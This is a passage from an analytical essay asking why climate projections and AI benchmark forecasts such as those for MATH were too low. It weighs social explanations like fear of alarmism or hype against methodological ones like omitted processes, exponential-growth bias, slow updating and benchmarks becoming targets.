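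Whoever is right, this case is about which questions scientists studied and what words they used. Lewandowsky says the research on the pause was not wrong and all confirmed continued warming, so the case doesn't show that contrarians caused anyone to publish a lower projection. Some scientists said that attacks affected them. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University thought that being a target "causes me to water down what I say", though he was talking about his public statements.

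### Do climate scientists privately expect worse?

If fear of sounding alarmist lowers climate projections, the published numbers should be lower than scientists' private estimates. If Brysse and colleagues are right that the tendency is stronger in groups, groups should also publish lower numbers than individuals. The numbers should be lowest where scientists are punished most for false alarms.

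The best-known evidence that climate scientists believed more in private than they said in public is from the late 1980s, after Hansen told Congress that greenhouse warming had begun. Scientists at a conference told the journalist Richard Kerr that in "a secret ballot" most of them would say the warming was probably there. They were uneasy that Hansen was telling Congress things they were reluctant to say themselves. This is good evidence that they were reticent about whether warming had started, but it doesn't show that they were reticent about how large it would become. The IPCC's temperature projections from about the same time turned out too high.

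Interviews with the ozone researchers Jonathan Shanklin and Neil Harris bear more directly on this question. Both said that IPCC reports had played down the danger. Harris thought part of the reason was that industry had "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer for leading the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity. But neither gave a number, and Shanklin was describing other people's guesses.

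Several scientists who wrote the 2007 ice-sheet estimate contradicted this explanation, telling interviewers that they had published their best judgment. One of them, Richard Alley, told Kerr that many people had wanted the IPCC to extrapolate but "we dug our heels in" because they didn't know enough. Alley may have been rationalising, but it's at least as likely that he meant it.

A higher private estimate would not necessarily be more accurate, either. In his 2007 paper, Hansen supposed that the ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, with the contribution doubling every decade after that. That gives about five metres by the 2090s, half of it in the last decade. Hansen conceded that he could not prove the doubling time, and two decades of measurements are a weak test of a curve that rises mostly at the end. If colleagues privately agreed with him but published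 one metre, their reticence could still have made the published figure more accurate.

It is also hard to compare groups with individuals. Individual scientists soon published much higher sea-level estimates than the IPCC's 2007 range, but scientists with a striking result have more reason to publish separately than those who agree with the IPCC. And the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, which governments must approve, lean towards the more severe end of the technical summaries behind them, whereas a simple effect of group caution would have made them milder.

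Attacks on climate scientists grew around 2009, when someone stole emails from researchers at the University of East Anglia. The IPCC still included rapid ice flow in its 2013 projections and drew a separate curve for the dangerous case in 2021. This result fits the explanation least well, because fear of attack should have made the reports more timid about ice. But the IPCC had better models by then, so the attacks may still have held its numbers below what they would otherwise have been. Brysse and colleagues also point out that pressure can backfire, because some scientists enjoy resisting it.

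### Forecasters with little to fear

The 2021 contest on AI benchmarks lacked most of the social pressure that climate scientists describe. The forecasters were not writing a joint report, and no government had to approve their numbers. The organisers paid for accuracy, so a forecaster who deliberately lowered her median could expect to earn less. The prizes were small, but forecasters also risked very little by giving a high number for a mathematics test, and their median forecast was still far too low.

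Fear of sounding alarmist could have affected outside forecasters indirectly. If AI researchers habitually understate what their systems can do, outsiders who rely on their papers will start from too low an estimate, even if they don't share that fear. Domain experts, who depend less on such papers, did forecast higher than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but greater knowledge of AI could also explain that.

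Researchers' informal remarks are also weak evidence against fear as the explanation. If researchers were hiding bold expectations, they should have been bolder in conversation than in writing, but Jacob Steinhardt found the reverse. The evidence is weak because it is one person's impression of different groups of people.

Group discussion did not lower the superforecasters' MATH forecasts in the 2022 tournament. Any pull towards a cautious consensus was weaker than the effect of Minerva's release.

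Company leaders have the opposite incentive, since bold predictions attract investors and staff. Their forecasts were slightly too high, which fits the idea that people's interests affect their forecasts. However, leaders also see unreleased models, which could have raised their forecasts even if they had no wish to impress anyone. Their optimism therefore doesn't show that everyone else was holding back.

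No consensus report could have caused the early misses in AI forecasting. The closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, years after the 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament. If committee drafting makes climate assessments cautious, something else must have caused the misses in the AI forecasts.

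The report could still develop the same conservative bias. Comparing its writers' private estimates with the final text would reveal this, but only if the text made claims specific enough to be wrong. A statement that progress may be fast or slow can't be too low, but it is of little use to readers.

### Fear of hype

AI researchers who predict rapid progress often worry less about sounding alarmist than about sounding promotional. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found in a survey that only 3% of AI researchers named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry. Most of them would probably not find a high benchmark forecast frightening, but they could still find it embarrassing, because AI has a long history of failed promises. *Facing AI extinction* (2023) argues that by 2012, after several cycles of promise and failure, most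 of the field had stopped asking "what if we succeed".

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argued that researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers use human language, had overreacted to hype. By "underclaiming", Bowman means describing the best current systems as much less capable than they are. The paper appeared in October 2021, just after the benchmark contest closed.

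One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 experiment on reading comprehension. Researchers altered the questions' source passages in ways that confused AI systems but not people, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, halving the errors. Later papers still cited the 2017 result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems".

Bowman also took a random sample of ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None tested a model released after the summer of 2019, and five tested only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design scored 96%.

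Bowman gives other causes besides fear of hype. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers often choose an old model to compare their results with earlier ones. Some cite papers carelessly. Others may stress a system's limits to discourage companies from deploying something harmful, but Bowman thinks this will backfire when the companies see that the system works. Scepticism was also partly rational, because systems with high benchmark scores had so often disappointed in practice.

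Bowman's examples show that underclaiming happened, but not how common it was compared with overclaiming, which Bowman also found in the research literature. The examples are also about what systems could already do, so they matter for forecasts only because a forecast starts from an estimate of current abilities.

A survey the following year suggests that researchers were not hiding much optimism. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, including Bowman, 2022) asked 327 active researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, and how many of their colleagues would. One statement was that existing techniques, with far more computing power and data, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree, but only 17% did, the largest such gap in the survey.

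Most researchers doubted that bigger models would be enough, and about half thought that solving some important problems would require building in explicit knowledge of linguistic structure. They also overestimated how many of their colleagues believed in scaling. This looks like pluralistic ignorance in reverse. If researchers had privately believed in scaling and kept quiet for fear of seeming gullible, they should have underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them.

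However, the statement about scaling was extreme, and researchers could reject it and still expect high scores on MATH. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. About 5% of eligible researchers responded, and Americans were overrepresented. Still, Michael and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022, just before Minerva's release, so it is a fairly direct record of what researchers believed when the forecasts failed.

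Their doubts seem to have been sincere. Fear of hype may have contributed to them, because researchers who read years of papers about the failures of old models would come to expect less of new ones. That would resemble Freudenburg and Muselli's account, in which distorted evidence lowers private beliefs too. But the delay in testing new models would have had much the same effect even if nobody had worried about hype. The same delay affected MATH. The best published score before the 2021 contest came from a 2019 model, so a forecaster who took it as the state of the art was starting from old evidence, whatever the reason for the delay.

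## Could shared faults of method explain both errors?

A faulty method can make a forecast too low even if the forecaster isn't influenced by fear. The most convincing explanation of this kind is that forecasters in both fields left out whatever nobody could yet quantify. Forecasters may also treat a curve as a straight line, revise their beliefs too slowly or average away the extremes, but these faults explain less.

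### Leaving out what nobody can calculate

A forecaster who adds up only the effects she can calculate will get too low a total if the missing effects would mostly have raised it.

The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range left out any speeding-up of the ice sheets because, according to the summary quoted by RealClimate, "a basis in published literature is lacking". The technical part of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) adds that no models yet existed for key processes that could make the ice sheets discharge ice rapidly. Brysse and colleagues also noted in 2013 that no IPCC projection had yet included the carbon in thawing permafrost.

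Omission explains the low figures for ice sheets well, but it explains the Arctic sea-ice error less well, because the models did include sea ice and simulated too little loss per degree of warming. Omission can also make projections too high, as in the 1970s models that ignored the deep ocean and projected too much warming for a given forcing.

In AI, the forecast left out new ways of training and prompting models. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the benchmark, estimated what bigger models alone would achieve. When GPT-2 was enlarged from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take another 26 tenfold increases, which gives roughly the 10³⁵ parameters that the paper estimated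 and called impractical.

They were about right about the effect of model size. On the same trend, a model with PaLM's 540 billion parameters should score about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 had extra training in mathematics and PaLM did not. Minerva then passed 50% without any increase in size. The table splits Minerva's lead over the old record into steps, using the scores Lewkowycz and colleagues reported.

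| Step | Score on MATH | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, the earlier record | 6.9% | – |
| PaLM, a far larger general model | 8.8% | 0.26 |
| Further training on technical text | 33.6% | 1.66 |
| Majority vote over 64 attempts | 50.3% | 0.69 |

The last two steps make up 90% of the rise. That share depends on the order of the steps, since the same kind of training raised the smallest model's score only to 14.1%. Model size helped mostly when combined with the new methods.

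A careful reader in 2021 could have anticipated one of these ingredients, because Hendrycks and colleagues had found that extra training on mathematics exercises let a small model match one 130 times larger. Another ingredient was harder to anticipate. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step, but Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models became less accurate when they wrote out a solution before answering. A forecaster who counted only proven methods would reasonably have left out this second ingredient.

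The contest's forecasters made some allowance for new methods. Their median of 52% for 2025 was far higher than larger models alone could have reached, so they must have expected some breakthrough, but later than it came. Jacob Steinhardt's forecast a year later shows how a forecaster can allow for improvements she can't name. He listed specific sources of progress on MATH and could easily imagine them adding 14 points, which would have raised the record to about 64%. But he also looked at the overall trend, and his median came close to the actual result.

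Omissions also bias forecasts in a more consistent direction in AI than in climate. An overlooked process may warm the planet or cool it, but an overlooked AI method can't lower a benchmark record, because only a higher score replaces the record. Forecasters can still expect too much from new methods, as they apparently did for images altered to fool AI.

The two omissions are similar faults, but they probably need different remedies. The ice was already speeding up when the IPCC wrote its report, but the IPCC had no model of the speedup. Some of what the AI forecasters missed had not yet been invented, or had failed when researchers tried it.

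### Reading a curve as a straight line

People tend to picture exponential growth as a straight line. Psychologists call this exponential-growth bias, and research on it goes back to the 1970s. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, notes that earlier studies found the bias even among people with an advanced education in mathematics.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average answers lay almost on a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. People can know about this bias and still show it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of participants expected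 other people to underestimate case numbers, and then did so themselves. They did better when the researchers described the growth as a doubling time.

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, sees the same mistake in claims that AI progress is stalling, according to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*. But benchmark scores can't grow exponentially for long, because they stop at 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an S-shaped curve instead. If *C* is a model's capability, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark and α a slope that depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty, then

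score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

Taking log-odds turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = α(*C* − *D*)

If benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, steady growth in capability hardly moves the score at first, then raises it quickly, and then has little effect again near the top. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes a system from 2% to about 5%, but from 50% to 73%. Ho and colleagues fitted this model to 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks, and they estimated that the capability of the best systems rose roughly in a straight line over time. They chose the S-shape beforehand, so the fit doesn't prove that it is right, but earlier scores had roughly followed it.

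Todd's rule that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20% is nearly right in log-odds, where the two steps are 0.71 and 0.81. The rule fails at higher scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

The actual gain on MATH was about 7.5 times the forecast gain in percentage points, but only about 3.9 times in log-odds. The bend in the curve therefore explains part of the miss, and the rest comes from misjudging how fast AI would improve.

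Even the part of the error that the bend explains doesn't show that anyone extrapolated in a straight line. The forecasters gave medians for each of four years, and those medians curve upwards.

| June of | Median forecast | Expected gain in points | Expected gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 5.8 | 0.67 |
| 2023 | 21% | 8.3 | 0.60 |
| 2024 | 31% | 10 | 0.52 |
| 2025 | 52% | 21 | 0.88 |

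The crowd expected larger gains in points each year but broadly similar gains in log-odds. Its forecast therefore had roughly the right shape but was too slow. At 0.67 a year in log-odds, AI would have needed almost four years to make the progress it made in less than one.

Forecasters could not easily judge in advance how fast scores would rise. Ho and colleagues point out that scores are especially hard to forecast before the steep part of the curve, and that their own method probably overestimates the difficulty of a new benchmark when nearly every system scores low on it, as was the case with MATH in 2021.

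Climate models calculate melting and warming from physical equations, so they have less need to extend a line by eye. The IPCC did assume a straight line in one place in 2007, when it illustrated what faster ice flow might add to sea level:

extra rise per year = 0.32 mm × (warming ÷ 0.63°C)

Recent acceleration in ice flow added an estimated 0.32 mm a year to sea level rise between 1993 and 2003, when the world had warmed by 0.63°C since the late nineteenth century. If that contribution grows in proportion to warming, three degrees would add about 1.5 mm a year. If the ice sheets' contribution instead doubles every decade, as James Hansen assumed, it would reach more than 250 mm a year by the 2090s.

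Assuming that change will accelerate doesn't always improve a forecast. Some of the scientists who expected Arctic summer ice to vanish before 2020 had extrapolated a curve, and a straighter line would have been more accurate. Exponential-growth bias is real, but it looks like a minor cause of the MATH error, and in climate it is relevant mainly to the ice sheets.

### Revising beliefs too slowly

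In a classic type of experiment, the researcher has two bags with different mixes of colored poker chips, picks one at random and draws chips from it. Participants then say how likely it is that the chips came from a particular bag. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, summarized research showing that people changed their minds in the right direction but not far enough. It took between two and five observations to move them as far as one observation should have.

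Suppose one bag is 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. Each red chip drawn should multiply the odds that the bag is the mostly red one by 7/3, and each blue chip should divide them by the same number. After eight red chips and four blue, the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Someone who needs two chips to shift the odds as much as one should reaches only 84%, and someone who needs five reaches 66%. Edwards thought people understood each chip well enough but combined them badly.

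Later research limits how far this result applies. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found less conservatism when each chip was less informative. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested weaker evidence than most earlier experimenters had. Participants overreacted to signals that were right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted to stronger ones. On the fitted curve, evidence that should raise someone's probability estimate from 50% to 95% raises it to only about 88%. Prices in sports betting and share-option markets showed a similar pattern.

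Minerva's result was strong evidence about AI progress, so this research would predict that forecasters reacted too little to it. The reactions were mixed. Superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts a good deal, while Hypermind's crowd stayed too low on MMLU. Todd's habit of forecasting halfway between the old trend and the faster one also looks like slow updating, though his uncertainty about the trend could justify it.

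Slow updating makes a forecast late, and whether a late forecast is too low depends on where the quantity is going. Say that it grows by *g* each year, and that each year the forecaster moves her estimate a fraction *k* of the way towards the latest value. If the gap between the true value and her estimate is *e* this year, next year it will be

(1 − *k*)*e* + *g*.

The gap stops changing when *e* = *g* ÷ *k*. If she moves halfway each time, her estimate ends up two years' growth too low. If the quantity is shrinking, her estimate ends up too high, and if it wanders up and down without a trend, her errors fall on both sides.

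One objection to anchoring (staying close to an earlier estimate) as an explanation is that it should produce errors in both directions. This objection holds for climate sensitivity, which scientists treat as more or less fixed, but not for sea level. Because sea level keeps rising, anchoring tends to make estimates too low. The IPCC's deadlines for new research also make its assessments lag behind the latest findings.

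Forecasters can also anchor on a trend instead of a level. Their forecasts then lag only when the trend changes. This would explain why forecasts that had caught up with AI progress could be too low again after it accelerated. It would also explain some of the Arctic overestimates, which came from people who expected the fast melting of 2007 to 2012 to continue.

Measurements can share an error even when the quantity being measured has no trend, as with physical constants. Between 1935 and 1941, several measurements of the speed of light agreed on a value 17 kilometres a second below today's. Physicists call this a bandwagon effect, and it does not generally favour low values.

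Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, studied how often such errors exceed the stated uncertainty. One of their examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. According to the blog Overcoming Bias, they found that about 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2% of the time, and that the median share across seven smaller sets of estimates was 14%.

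The problem has not gone away. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements from physics, medicine and other fields. For physical constants, two measurements differed by more than five times their combined uncertainty in 7.8% of comparisons. If the error bars were accurate and the errors followed a bell curve, that would happen in fewer than one in a million comparisons. The rate was 12% among laboratories that measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Those laboratories had little to anchor on, so unnoticed measurement errors must be a large part of the problem.

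Overly narrow ranges help explain why the 2022 results on MATH and MMLU landed so far out in the forecasters' distributions, but not why both were on the high side. Slow updating can explain the direction only if the quantity being forecast keeps rising, which is true of benchmark records more than of most climate variables.

### Averaging away the extremes

Averaging climate model runs removes most of their chance variation. If *n* runs fluctuate independently by a typical amount *s*, their average fluctuates by only *s* ÷ √*n*, or about 13% of *s* for 56 runs. The real Arctic has its full natural variability, so it can stray from the average in either direction, as September ice has done.

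A crowd's median hides disagreement. If seven forecasters expect a score of 12% and three expect 50%, the median is 12%, and it would still be 12% if the three raised their forecasts to 90%. (The mean would rise from about 23% to about 35%.) The extremes missing from a model average are mostly due to chance, but the three high forecasts are opinions, and the people who made them may know something the others don't.

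Averaging forecasters' whole probability distributions keeps some of the minority's view, which taking the median can discard. If seven forecasters give a 2% chance to a score above 50% and three give it 30%, the median probability is 2% but the average is about 10%.

Neither kind of averaging is biased low by itself, because a median ignores a few very low forecasts as easily as a few very high ones. Something else must cause the people or results on the high side to get less weight. Brysse and colleagues believe that consensus assessments do treat the two sides differently, avoiding dramatic outcomes in particular, but this is their social explanation again, with averaging as the way it takes effect.

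Probably few forecasters in the 2021 contest expected a MATH score as high as the actual result, which was above the 95th percentile of the combined forecast. If Hypermind combined the forecasts by taking a simple average of their probabilities, at most one forecaster in ten can have given a score that high at least an even chance. Reporting the full spread would have been more informative than reporting the median, but it would not have prevented the miss.

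### Benchmarks as targets

Whatever faults of method the two fields share, they also differ greatly because AI developers work to raise benchmark scores, whereas measuring ice does not change how it behaves.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to improve on their results. They released 5,000 test problems, along with 7,500 practice problems with full solutions and 23 gigabytes of exercises for teaching models the basics. By 2023, MATH and GSM8k, a set of school word problems, were "the de-facto standard benchmarks" for mathematics. *Llemma* (2023) uses both to evaluate another language model given further training in the subject.

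Developers can aim at a benchmark without training on its questions. Google did not train Minerva on MATH's practice problems, but it did train it on technical text chosen to improve the skill that MATH measures. Ho and colleagues found what they call weak evidence of similar specialisation in newer models. Anthropic's models scored higher on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's tended to do the reverse. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories build in the skills they hope will be economically valuable, which he takes as a sign that their models do not generalise well.

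If Patel is right, a forecast can underestimate progress on a benchmark without underestimating AI progress in general by as much, because the score also reflects people's decisions to work on that problem. Where few people work on a benchmark, progress may fall short of forecasts, as it perhaps did on the hard QuALITY questions.

Climate has a similar feedback, but it works in the opposite direction. A frightening projection may lead governments to cut emissions, and the planet will then warm less than projected. Climate scientists avoid having to predict this reaction by stating which emissions path they assume. The MATH forecasters, however, had to guess whether a company with one of the world's largest language models would apply it to school mathematics within a year.
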